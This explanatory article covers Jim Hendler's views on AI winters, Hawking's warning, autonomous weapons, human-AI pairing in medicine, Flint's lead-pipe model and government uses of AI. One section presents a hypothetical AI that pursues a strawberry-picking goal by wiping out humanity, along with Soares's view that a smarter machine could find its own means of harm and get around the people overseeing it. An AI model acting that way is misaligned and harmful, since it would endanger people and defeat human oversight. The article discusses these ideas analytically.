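# Jim Hendler's public views on AI hype, risk and regulation

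## Who Jim Hendler is, and his 2008 warning about overpromising

James (Jim) Hendler is an American computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. He is one of the originators of the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data online in a form that both programs and people can interpret. He has publicly defended AI as a technology while disputing much of what others expect of it, including Stephen Hawking's prediction that it could end the human race. He has also criticised the way governments use AI, and in recent years he has increasingly argued for regulation. In a 2008 editorial, he warned that AI research could be about to lose its funding, as it had before.

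### Career and ties to industry

Hendler has worked in AI since 1977, the year before he received his bachelor's degree from Yale. He wrote his doctorate at Brown University on planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. He finished it in 1986, shortly before the AI industry of the 1980s failed. A book he edited on expert systems, that industry's main product, came out in 1988.

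He became a professor at the University of Maryland and later worked at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as chief scientist of the Information Systems Office. In 1999 he started a programme there that funded early Semantic Web languages. Two years later he presented the Semantic Web to general readers in *Scientific American*, with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and the computer scientist Ora Lassila. He moved to RPI in January 2007. In 2025 AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, gave him its Feigenbaum Prize, which RPI counts among the field's most prestigious honours.

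Hendler first advised governments on open data. According to RPI's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021), the federal government chose him in 2010 as an "Internet Web Expert" to advise on Data.gov, its site for public datasets, and New York State made him its Open Data Advisor in 2013. In 2015 he joined a science advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security.

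He has also held two posts at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, with nearly 100,000 members. He chaired its US Technology Policy Committee from 2018 to 2021, and in July 2021 he took over the Technology Policy Council, which sets the society's policy agenda worldwide. Both bodies publish statements, brief officials and sometimes write to courts, but they have no power to regulate. Under Hendler, the US committee called for a moratorium on facial recognition and filed a brief with the Supreme Court in a case that affected security researchers. He explained the council's purpose to RPI by saying, "Policy is often made by people who don't understand the technology." Each body adopts its statements collectively, so they are weaker evidence of Hendler's own opinions than what he signs or says himself.

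Hendler makes many of his own statements on the radio. He has been a regular member of the Roundtable panel on WAMC, a public radio station in Albany, New York, since 2018. The station elected him to its board of trustees in May 2024.

Hendler works with the industry he comments on, most closely with IBM. In 2017 he became RPI's lead in a joint health-data centre with the company, and in 2019 he became director of a larger RPI-IBM collaboration on AI research. He has since directed the two institutions' Future of Computing Research Collaboration. He has also served on the advisory boards of the software companies TopQuadrant, Franz and Timbr.AI, and of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a large archive of web pages. In 2024 he joined the steering committee of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open development of AI. Such ties are ordinary for a senior computer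 scientist in the United States, and all of these are public.

### What an AI winter is

An AI winter is a period in which disappointment with AI leads to deep cuts in its funding. The phrase dates from 1984, when the field was booming, and the historian Thomas Haigh describes its origin in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. At that year's AAAI meeting, the Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a panel by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the US military's AI programme would collapse, Japan would abandon its own, every startup would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists of the time feared. He thought the scenario unlikely, but according to Haigh it was coming true by the end of the decade.

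Popular histories usually put an earlier winter in the 1970s. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council and reported in 1973 that its discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised". The government then ended its support for AI research at most British universities. In the United States, DARPA had given a few laboratories millions of dollars with almost no conditions until Congress confined the agency to work with a direct military purpose. In one example from the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, DARPA believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that would take spoken commands from a pilot. The system they delivered recognised English only when the speaker used the words in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a grant worth three million dollars a year.

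The same article quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on how the promises grew so large. Researchers promised DARPA too much in their first proposals and then delivered less. They felt that they could not promise less the second time, so they promised more, until some of the agency's staff lost patience. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because each new exaggeration makes sense for a laboratory that needs its next grant. The whole field suffers the consequences later.

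The AI boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. The most famous, XCON, turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing specifications at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It began with 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 corporations were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. DARPA had also returned to AI in 1983, promising Congress that its programme would have direct military applications and choosing self-driving vehicles as a test case.

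Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but they proved costly to maintain and needed scarce experts of their own. Haigh writes that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and that few other companies could sustain that. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers with processors designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used, collapsed the same year.

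Haigh accepts this second winter but not the first. In an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, he found that membership in the ACM's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, when the first winter was supposedly at its worst. He concedes that the loss of DARPA money probably hurt the most visible laboratories. Hendler's 2008 argument relies heavily on those cuts, so the extent of the damage matters.

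### The argument of the 2008 editorial

By 2008, Hendler had been saying for about a decade that the AI winter was over. In 1999, he and Devika Subramanian wrote "Spring is here!" in the AAAI newsletter. Hendler and Lassila (2006), in the slides *Semantic Web @ 5*, placed the end of the winter in the 1990s and listed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and the Mars rover among the signs of AI's rebirth. Hendler also wrote an op-ed on the future of AI for the trade publication *Electronic Design* in January 2006, according to the University of Maryland's *Hendler writes op-ed on the future of artificial intelligence* (2006). The op-ed is probably *Artificial Intelligence Eyes Smart Future*, an optimistic article about home robots and the driverless vehicles that had crossed a desert course in a DARPA competition.

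Haigh treats the period from the late 1980s to about 2010 as one long slump, with no spring in between. He cites a large collection of English texts in which mentions of artificial intelligence were still falling in 2010, when they were at less than a third of their peak. By that measure, the last AI winter had not ended when Hendler warned of another in 2008.

Hendler (2008) gave the warning in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, published in the March/April 2008 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine he had edited. In the abstract, he asked whether the field was headed for a new winter and answered, "Not if we take action now."

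*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a paper that advises language technology researchers on dealing with the press, gives the fullest account of Hendler's reasoning. According to the paper, Hendler attributed the AI winter of the 1980s to three conditions that came together. One was the fall in US government funding during the 1970s, which took five to ten years to have an effect because already approved projects ran their course. To explain why governments cut funding, Hendler quoted Lighthill's verdict about promises, and he wrote that the British cuts "created a bow-wave effect that led to funding cuts across Europe".

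Another condition was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, in Hendler's word, although these worked in industry, and preferred topics on which they had made less progress. As a result, the field's best example probably no longer counted as AI when funders asked what AI had achieved.

Hendler's remaining cause was cheap hardware. The computers needed to run AI programs fell steeply in price, which upset the existing order among those who did the research. It also ruined the makers of Lisp machines, since customers could now run the same language on ordinary workstations. (Franz, one of the companies Hendler has advised, sold Lisp software of that kind.)

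Overpromising plays a smaller part in Hendler's explanation than in Moravec's. Broken promises lead funders to make cuts, but the cuts do the lasting harm. *AI winter* describes a pipeline in which basic research feeds applied research, which feeds products, so cutting money at one end causes a shortage at the other years later. Most accounts of expert systems say that they failed because they were brittle, meaning that they could make absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs. Hendler argued that this was avoidable. In his view, the research that could have cured the brittleness had lost its funding a decade earlier, so by the late 1980s product developers had nothing new to draw on.

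He saw the same thing starting again in 2008. Funders in the United States and the European Union were moving money from basic AI research to applications and to joint work with established sciences, in fields such as bioinformatics. Given the delay, he expected the winter in the 2010s. His own specialty, the Semantic Web, was one of the applications drawing interest, so he was objecting to a trend from which it stood to gain. He also knew from his years at DARPA how a funding agency chooses what to fund.

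The delay between a funding cut and a downturn is the most useful part of Hendler's argument, because it explains how a field can look healthy while the research it will later depend on is being cut. It is also the hardest part to test, because a window of five to ten years lets one find some budget cut before almost any downturn. Haigh's membership figures do not settle the matter, since they count people interested in AI, while the pipeline depends on what the leading laboratories could afford to study. Haigh's explanation of the expert-system crash is a more serious rival. He argues that companies could not find or pay the staff to maintain the rules, which would have been true whatever DARPA had done in 1974. Hendler could reply that better basic research might have produced systems that learned from data and needed less maintenance, and perhaps it would have. But work on neural networks,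 the approach that eventually delivered this, had also lost favour for intellectual reasons, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. Hendler's explanation seems plausible as one cause among several.

Hendler's abstract used "we" to address the magazine's readers, many of them AI researchers. His diagnosis suggests that it would have helped to defend basic research while applications were fashionable and to claim credit for AI that already worked. Wilson applies the second point to today's researchers, suggesting they remind journalists that language technology produced early spam filters and searchable archives. Wilson also urges them to keep expectations realistic, because modesty harms a field much less than a sudden collapse of interest. Wilson is more careful than Hendler about prediction, and notes that judging whether the three conditions hold at any given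 time is partly subjective.

The AI winter that Hendler feared for the 2010s did not come. Neural networks, which researchers had kept studying under names such as machine learning, revived strongly after 2012, and by August 2025 forecasters expected large technology companies to invest $364 billion in AI that year. Hendler had been watching public research agencies, but the money that drove the revival came largely from companies.

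## His answer to predictions of catastrophe, 2014 to 2018

In *Fear Not, AI May Be Our New Best Partners in Creative Solutions*, an interview for Emerj's website about AI in business, Hendler recalled that critics used to insist AI was "never going to work". By the mid-2010s, they were telling the field that "this stuff is starting to work, we're scared." He thought self-driving cars and speech recognition had a lot to do with the change.

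The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known statement of this fear on 2 December 2014. The BBC had asked him about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking said such primitive AI had proved very useful. But according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said full AI, able to match or surpass people, "could spell the end of the human race".

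The danger he had in mind was a machine that could improve itself without people. It would redesign itself faster and faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

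Hawking's later statements gave more weight to AI's possible benefits. In 2016 he said that powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", as International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Over* reported. A year later, according to MacDailyNews' *A.I. could be worst event in the history of our civilization* (2017), he said AI might help people infinitely, sideline them or destroy them. Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, had used almost the same words in the BBC's 2014 article, where he was one of the less pessimistic people quoted.

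### Hendler's reply

Hendler replied in a talk called "Artificial Intelligence: Existential Threat or Our Best Hope for the Future?" and in the Emerj interview. The exact date of each is uncertain, but he was speaking on the subject within months of Hawking's warning. In March 2015, the blogger MacLeod (2015) linked to his TEDxBaltimore talk, "Artificial Intelligence vs Humans". The interview probably dates from 2015 or 2016, since it came after the warning and mentions a new CBS/Vanity Fair poll on superintelligent AI.

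He argued that existing machines were nowhere near conscious. In Emerj's paraphrase, he found it odd to be asking already whether machines that evolved on their own might replace people in society and culture. In the talk he added that recognizing something is different from knowing about it. An image classifier of the time could learn to pick out a dog from thousands of labelled photographs, but it had no information about whether dogs eat or why someone might be looking for one that had run away. A person who can name an animal usually knows such things, so it was easy to assume the program did too.

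That was a fair description of image classifiers in 2015, but it is a much less useful guide to AI in general now that language models can answer questions about the things they name.

Hendler saw risks in AI as well as benefits. In the talk he said that AI "done wrong" was frightening, and that AI "done right" might help with cancer, inequality and climate change. He took a similar position in *Social Machines*, a 2016 book for general readers that he wrote with the research scientist Alice Mulvehill. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's 2017 announcement of the book, also titled *Social Machines*, he described optimists who see hope and pessimists who see fear, and said that "the truth lies somewhere in between".

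This sounds close to what Hawking was saying by then, but the two positions have different consequences. Hawking thought that either extreme could happen and that nobody knew which. That is a strong reason to work on preventing the worst case, even if it is unlikely. Someone who expects an outcome in the middle has less reason to do so and can concentrate on the ordinary problems of a useful technology, as Hendler mostly did.

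### Autonomous weapons and the false alarm of 1983

Hendler made an exception for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. He told Emerj that they were "a real concern", though one that had little to do with superintelligence. He was worried about "computers being put in places where human judgment is still really needed." Such a weapon can be dangerous because its software is too limited for the job. In 2017, Hawking listed powerful autonomous weapons among the dangers of AI, so the two men agreed on this point.

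Hendler illustrated the worry with a Soviet false alarm. As Emerj retells it, in 1983 a computer system prompted a Russian officer at a nuclear facility to launch a missile in response to an apparent American attack. The officer hesitated because he saw no other warning signs, and his judgment saved thousands of American lives.

The journalist David Hoffman tells the story differently in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the Cold War arms race. The officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty on the night of 26 September 1983 at a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov's duty was to report an attack to his superiors; he had no missile to fire, and the country's leaders would decide whether to retaliate. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.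 He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Emerj paraphrases the story, so the mistake may be the interviewer's. The mistake matters because Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership could still have stopped a counterattack after him. Nobody can say how many lives he saved, though a nuclear exchange would have killed millions of people in both countries. Hendler's point still holds, because the system rated its warning as highly reliable and Petrov overruled it using knowledge about how wars start that was not built into the software.

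Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or overrule an AI system's decisions. It worked that night because Petrov was willing to doubt the machine and had reason to. An officer who trusted the screen and passed the warning on would also have counted as a human in the loop, which is a problem for any policy that requires only that a person be present.

According to Emerj, Hendler thought the same sort of failure could happen again through a bug or a hacker. He did not yet have rules to propose. "We don't know enough to make policy around these technologies," he said, "and that's where we get into trouble." He wanted more discussion of the middle ground between halting AI and automating everything.

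### Pairing people with machines

For that middle ground, Hendler proposed pairing people with computers and giving each the work it does better. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had set out a similar idea in a 1960 essay, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Hendler's main example from science was Galaxy Zoo, a project in which members of the public sort pictures of galaxies by type. People did the sorting because, in his view, they were better at recognising patterns. The computer checked whether answers agreed by showing the same picture to several volunteers, and sometimes to the same volunteer again, and gave more weight to those who were consistent.

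Galaxy Zoo's volunteers produced a large body of reliable classifications, but the division of labour between people and computers did not last. By the time Hendler assigned pattern recognition to people, computers were already learning to do it from them. Sander Dieleman, Kyle Willett and Joni Dambre (2015) trained a neural network on the volunteers' answers. On images where the volunteers largely agreed, the network matched their consensus more than 99% of the time for most questions.

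He also wanted to use computers to search the scientific literature. He told Emerj that many scientists spend years on hypotheses that turn out to be wrong, when evidence against them had already appeared in another field's journals. Programs could alert them to such evidence. "Unfortunately most of this technology is being used to promotes better ads," he said in the published transcript.

*Social Machines* added chess to the list of examples. The publisher's announcement, Apress' *Will your next doctor be a human being—or a machine?* (2016), says that "chess centaurs", teams of a person and a computer, had outperformed both the best people and the best computers. That was true of some tournaments in the 2000s, but chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing.

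Medicine was the example he returned to most often. The book's announcements describe a computer that helps a doctor search the literature for a rare disease, while the doctor stays involved to fit the treatment to the patient's physical and psychological needs. On 2 April 2018, the IBM Center for The Business of Government broadcast an interview with Hendler (2018), *Prof. James Hendler, Director of the Institute for Data Exploration and Applications*. One of the three audio clips from it is titled "How Can AI Help Doctors?" The programme also covered the challenges AI presents to society and government, according to the Center.

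IBM had a commercial interest in this way of describing AI. Its paper *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* promoted "augmented intelligence", which would extend human understanding without "either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines". Hendler worked with IBM during these years, but he had independent reasons for his view, and many researchers without ties to the company shared it.

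### Do doctors and computers do better together?

In the Emerj interview, Hendler bases his case for pairing partly on experiments in which a doctor and a computer together seemed to diagnose more accurately than either alone. A doctor with a computer can fairly easily beat a doctor without one, but accuracy is a reason to keep the doctor only if the pair also beats the computer alone, which is harder.

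Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested both claims in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 earlier experiments in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a substantial gain, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

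The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide between options, which is what diagnosis usually involves. Who was better to begin with also mattered. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to help. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled good advice and accepted bad advice too often. Hendler's claim was therefore more plausible in 2015, when doctors were better than most diagnostic programs, than it is now. (Most of the experiments had people and AI share a single decision. Few tried giving each of them separate parts of the work, which is closer to what Hendler proposed.)

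Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with a language model. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 along with their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups.

More recent research is more favorable to Hendler. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled physicians' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. But a formula combined the diagnoses, so no physician had to decide whether to trust a model.

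A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening also strongly supports pairing doctors with AI over using doctors alone, though it had no group in which AI worked by itself. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, AI sorted one group's mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that 1.55 women per thousand in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Such a diagnosis often means that screening missed something. The trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse, and it succeeded. An earlier report found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

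Patients may gain less from AI than doctors do. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. They often left out necessary details or failed to pick the right answer from those the model suggested.

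Together, these studies support Hendler's preference for pairing doctors with machines over leaving them unaided, but not a general rule that the pair beats the machine alone. Whether it does depends on how people and machines divide the work, and on whether the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

Watson, which Hendler featured in his talk, did worse in medicine than any of these systems. The IBM system beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM supplied RPI with a version for research in 2013. IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from Watson for Oncology, whose training had relied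 on a small number of invented patients. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. Hendler had warned his own field in 2008 about the damage broken promises do, and Watson became one of the best-known examples in medical AI.

### The argument that needs no consciousness

The weakest part of Hendler's reply to Hawking is about consciousness, because the main argument for existential risk does not depend on machines being conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines superintelligence by performance, regardless of whether the system feels anything. In the words Wilks quotes, it means "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains.

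Wilks gives the example of an AI whose mission is to pick as many strawberries as possible, and which decides to wipe out humanity and turn the planet into a strawberry farm. For this to happen, the system's goal must leave out something people care about, the system must plan well enough to identify people as an obstacle, and it must be able to carry out the plan. None of these conditions requires consciousness or malice. Hawking made the same point, writing that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," in Reddit answers that Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

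Hendler was well placed to see this from his doctoral work, since planning programs pursue goals without any awareness of them.

His claim that the technology was still far away is more relevant, and most senior researchers agreed with it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI, a group that includes Hendler, when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 25% said never, and 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell disagreed in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the book's impact. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. A person can expect a danger to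 be decades away and still think that people should start preparing for it.

Hendler and Mulvehill (2016) begin *What Computers Can’t Do–Yet*, a chapter of *Social Machines*, with an old joke that AI is whatever computers cannot do yet, and go on to discuss past attempts to name a task that "computers will never do". They had to rewrite one chapter of the book twice as computers overtook people at Go. If the limits of AI move that quickly, the limits of 2015 offer little reassurance about a machine that might exist decades later.

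Hendler's best reply would have been that people should keep the power to overrule such a machine, as Petrov overruled the satellite warning. This fits with everything he said about weapons and medicine, but it assumes that people can recognise a bad decision and that the machine cannot bypass them. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, disputes the idea that AI becomes dangerous mainly when people hand it weapons. In a debate recorded in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, he said that "humanity is not a dangerous species because somebody else gave us guns". People made the guns themselves, and Soares expects that a machine smarter than people could likewise find its own means of doing harm.

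Hendler does not answer this argument in the talk or the interview. He argues that the danger was distant and that other dangers were more pressing, and both claims were reasonable in 2015. But they do not show that a much more capable machine would be safe, so they offer little support for his later estimate of "near zero" for existential risk.

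## Government use of AI: his criticisms and remedies, 2017 to 2022

In the mid-2010s, Hendler told Emerj that nobody knew enough yet to make policy about AI. By April 2019, government agencies were already using it, and he reviewed their record in an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The headline was *As governments adopt artificial intelligence there's little oversight and lots of danger*. He thought agencies sometimes used AI well, "and other times not quite so well."

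His simplest example of a good use was Emma, a chatbot that the Department of Homeland Security developed in 2015 to answer questions in ordinary English. By late 2016, the department reported, Emma was helping to answer nearly half a million questions a month, which left employees more time for complicated cases. That figure counts questions, so it does not measure how many people got a correct answer.

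His concerns included predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, and programs that help decide bail, criminal sentences and government hiring. He wrote that technical problems and limited data could bias all of these by race, gender or cultural background. He did not explain how, but policing offers an example. Arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, so software trained on them can forecast more crime in heavily patrolled areas. If the police then send more officers there, they will make more arrests, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast.

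### Lead pipes in Flint

Hendler's main example of a good use of AI that went wrong was in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water source without treating the new water properly, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. Flint had to replace the lead service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but its records were incomplete and often wrong. Digging up one line cost thousands of dollars.

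A team of computer scientists built a model that estimated the probability that each home's line was dangerous. The most useful predictors were the home's age, value and location. Crews inspected some homes cheaply with a water jet and a vacuum hose, and the team fed the results back into the model. The plan was then to send replacement crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.

According to Hendler, 80% of the pipes that crews dug up before the city used the system needed replacing. With the system, "the algorithm was right 70% of the time", and after officials dropped it, only 15% of the pipes were lead. He presented its use as a success and dropping it as a mistake, but by his figures the system made the digging less accurate than before.

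The 80% probably comes from the researchers' own paper, where it means something else. In *ActiveRemediation* (2018), Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues reported that 81.2% of the homes crews visited for replacement in 2016 and 2017 needed new pipes. The team was already advising the city for most of that time, although it had less influence over which homes got new pipes than over which ones crews inspected. In a simulation using the same homes, following the team's method throughout raised the figure to 98% and cut the cost of each successful replacement by about 11%. The gain Hendler wanted to describe was therefore a simulated one, from 81% to 98%.

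The 70% matches a count by the journalist Alexis Madrigal in Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), reprinted from *The Atlantic*. Through 2017, workers inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them. The 8,833 homes seem to include some that crews only inspected, and the researchers chose some of those because they were unsure about them. The 70% is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

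Before the researchers arrived, the city ran a pilot on 36 homes that officials had picked for risk factors such as high lead readings in the water. Crews found dangerous pipes at 33 of them, an even higher rate than 80%. But a high success rate is easy to get from the most obvious homes, and it is little help in finding the rest.

The 15% figure is sound, and it is the best evidence for the model. In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, dug without using the predictions and found lead at 1,567 of 10,531 properties (15%). *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compared those results with the model's earlier predictions. In the voting precinct where crews dug most, the model had predicted dangerous pipes at 14% of homes, and 417 excavations found practically none. In another precinct it had predicted them at 93% of homes, and nobody dug there. When the city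 went back to the model in 2019, the success rate nearly returned to its earlier level.

The same paper gives a formula for the average cost of replacing a line. Contractors received $5,000 for each replacement and $3,000 for digging up a line that turned out to be safe. If a share *r* of excavations finds a dangerous line, the average cost per replacement is 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1) dollars. That is about $6,300 when *r* is 70% and $22,000 when it is 15%. Some of the decline in 2018 had other causes, since the city had decided to dig at every house on selected blocks and had fewer lead pipes than experts had thought, but such causes don't explain the precinct results as easily.

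Hendler blamed local politics, and a public that did not understand why the system skipped some homes. Madrigal's reporting partly supports him. Residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and not theirs, and the mayor wanted work in every ward. AECOM's project manager said citizens were "just not going to trust" the computer model. But AECOM had also left five emails from one of the researchers unanswered. Residents also had good reason for doubt, because officials had dismissed their complaints about the water. Someone whose home the model rated as probably safe could still want to know for certain, and according to CBS News the city had to check every pipe. The model was valuable for finding the worst pipes first. In August 2026 the State of Michigan (2026) marked the completion of the replacement work.

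Since the United States had no government-wide oversight of AI, Hendler wrote in the essay, the best way to avoid abuses was to teach the public about appropriate uses of AI, through conversation between scientists, citizens and public administrators. Flint is a weak case for that remedy, because the city agreed to go back to the model after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued it. That agreement came in February 2019, two months before his essay appeared.

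### The 2017 letter on vetting immigrants

Hendler thought the public was sometimes right to distrust AI, and gave as an example a plan he had helped to oppose. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, asked companies for software for its Extreme Vetting Initiative. The software would search social media and other online sources to assess whether a person would be a "positively contributing member of society" or might commit a crime or a terrorist act. ICE took this wording from President Trump's first travel ban. Hendler described the targets as people seeking asylum, but the plan was aimed at visa applicants and foreign visitors more generally.

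According to *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019), ICE already had a system that used fixed rules to check visa applicants against government databases and returned a red or green light, which an officer then reviewed. The new system would have learned its own rules from examples. Hendler and about fifty other technologists wrote to the acting secretary that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments of the traits" in question.

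A positive contribution to society is hard to define. A program that learns from examples needs correctly labelled ones, and there is no agreed way to label a person as a contributor. The program could only copy the opinions of whoever did the labelling. Terrorism is easier to define, but very few people commit it.

Hendler explained the second difficulty as "data skew". How well a system predicts a trait depends partly on how common the trait is in the data it learns from. He wrote that in a database of 300 million Americans, a system could identify people of Indian descent fairly accurately if they were one in 100, because it would have three million examples. For a trait found in one person in a million, it would have only 300 examples, which he considered too few to learn from.

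### Why a good test would still fail

A separate problem, which more data would not solve, comes from the base rate, or how common a trait is in the population being screened. Suppose a test catches 99% of the people who have a trait and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. This hypothetical test would be far better than anything ICE could expect to buy.

If one person in a million has the trait, 300 of the 300 million people have it, and the test finds 297 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, producing about 3 million false positives, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 has the trait.

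If one person in 100 has the trait, the same test finds 2.97 million of the 3 million who do. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 297 million, which is another 2.97 million, so half the people it flags have the trait. Screening a smaller group, such as visa applicants, would reduce the totals but not change these proportions if the trait were equally rare among them.

Hendler argued that a lack of training data limits how good a test anyone can build, but engineers might find examples elsewhere. The low base rate limits even a very good test. If one person in a million has the trait, then for half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million. The letter's signatories wrote that "terrorist acts are extremely rare", which supports both arguments, but Hendler's essay developed only the one about training data. The base-rate argument is stronger.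 With so few real suspects, human oversight would not have rescued the plan either, because officials would have had to clear thousands of innocent people for each one.

ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018. Hendler wrote a year later, "Fortunately, our arguments proved convincing," but Sharma notes that the department did not acknowledge its critics' concerns. Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018) quotes a *Washington Post* report in which an official said that no "out-of-the-box" software could do the monitoring well enough. The letter may still have helped, along with opposition from members of Congress and from more than 50 other groups mentioned in the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018).

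The reason matters because the technologists had said that the task was impossible, while ICE had concluded only that nobody could sell it a finished product. ICE can therefore try again when the products improve. Language models can now process posts in many languages, which removes one of the obstacles of 2018, but another remains because terrorists are as rare as they were. In the meantime, ICE hired people to do the work, and General Dynamics won a $113 million contract to supply about 180 analysts to screen the social media activity of people the department had picked out.

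### The 2020 call to suspend facial recognition

In June 2020 the ACM's US Technology Policy Committee, chaired by Hendler, took a firmer position than he had in his essay. It called for governments and private bodies to immediately suspend present and future uses of facial recognition wherever harm to people's "established human and legal rights" was known or reasonably foreseeable (ACM, 2020). The committee had found that the technology too often produced results with clear ethnic, racial and gender bias.

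Later summaries omit parts of the statement. When Hendler changed posts in 2021, RPI described it as a call for a moratorium on private and governmental use, without the limiting condition. In 2022 Hendler himself described it as a call for a moratorium on government use, leaving out both the condition and private companies. Under the condition, the statement covers a police search for a suspect if the search could foreseeably lead to the sort of wrongful arrest that Hendler cited in 2024, but it does not cover unlocking one's own phone.

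Hendler's comment in the announcement was similar to the full text. He said the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not reliably unbiased enough for decisions that put people's lives, livelihoods or liberty at stake. He wanted a pause "until we can get this technology under proper controls." The committee also set out principles on accuracy, transparency, governance, risk management and accountability, which it hoped could become the basis of standards and regulations. The document was collective, but Hendler's comment shows that he personally supported a pause.

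### Legal definitions for social media

Hendler asked for law more directly in 2021, though on a subject largely unrelated to government use of AI. Facebook's Oversight Board had upheld the company's ban on Donald Trump for the time being, but noted that Facebook's rules did not define an indefinite suspension. In comments that ExpertFile's *James Hendler* reproduces, he said that if Trump sued to get an account back, there was no legal framework for settling the dispute and no law setting out what a platform must or must not do.

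He compared this with libel and slander, where courts have long decided what counts as damage and who is responsible for it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely frees internet companies from legal responsibility for what their users post. He thought the law no longer suited companies with audiences of hundreds of millions. He wanted a framework that would answer three questions: "What are we looking for? What happens when we find it? And who's responsible?"

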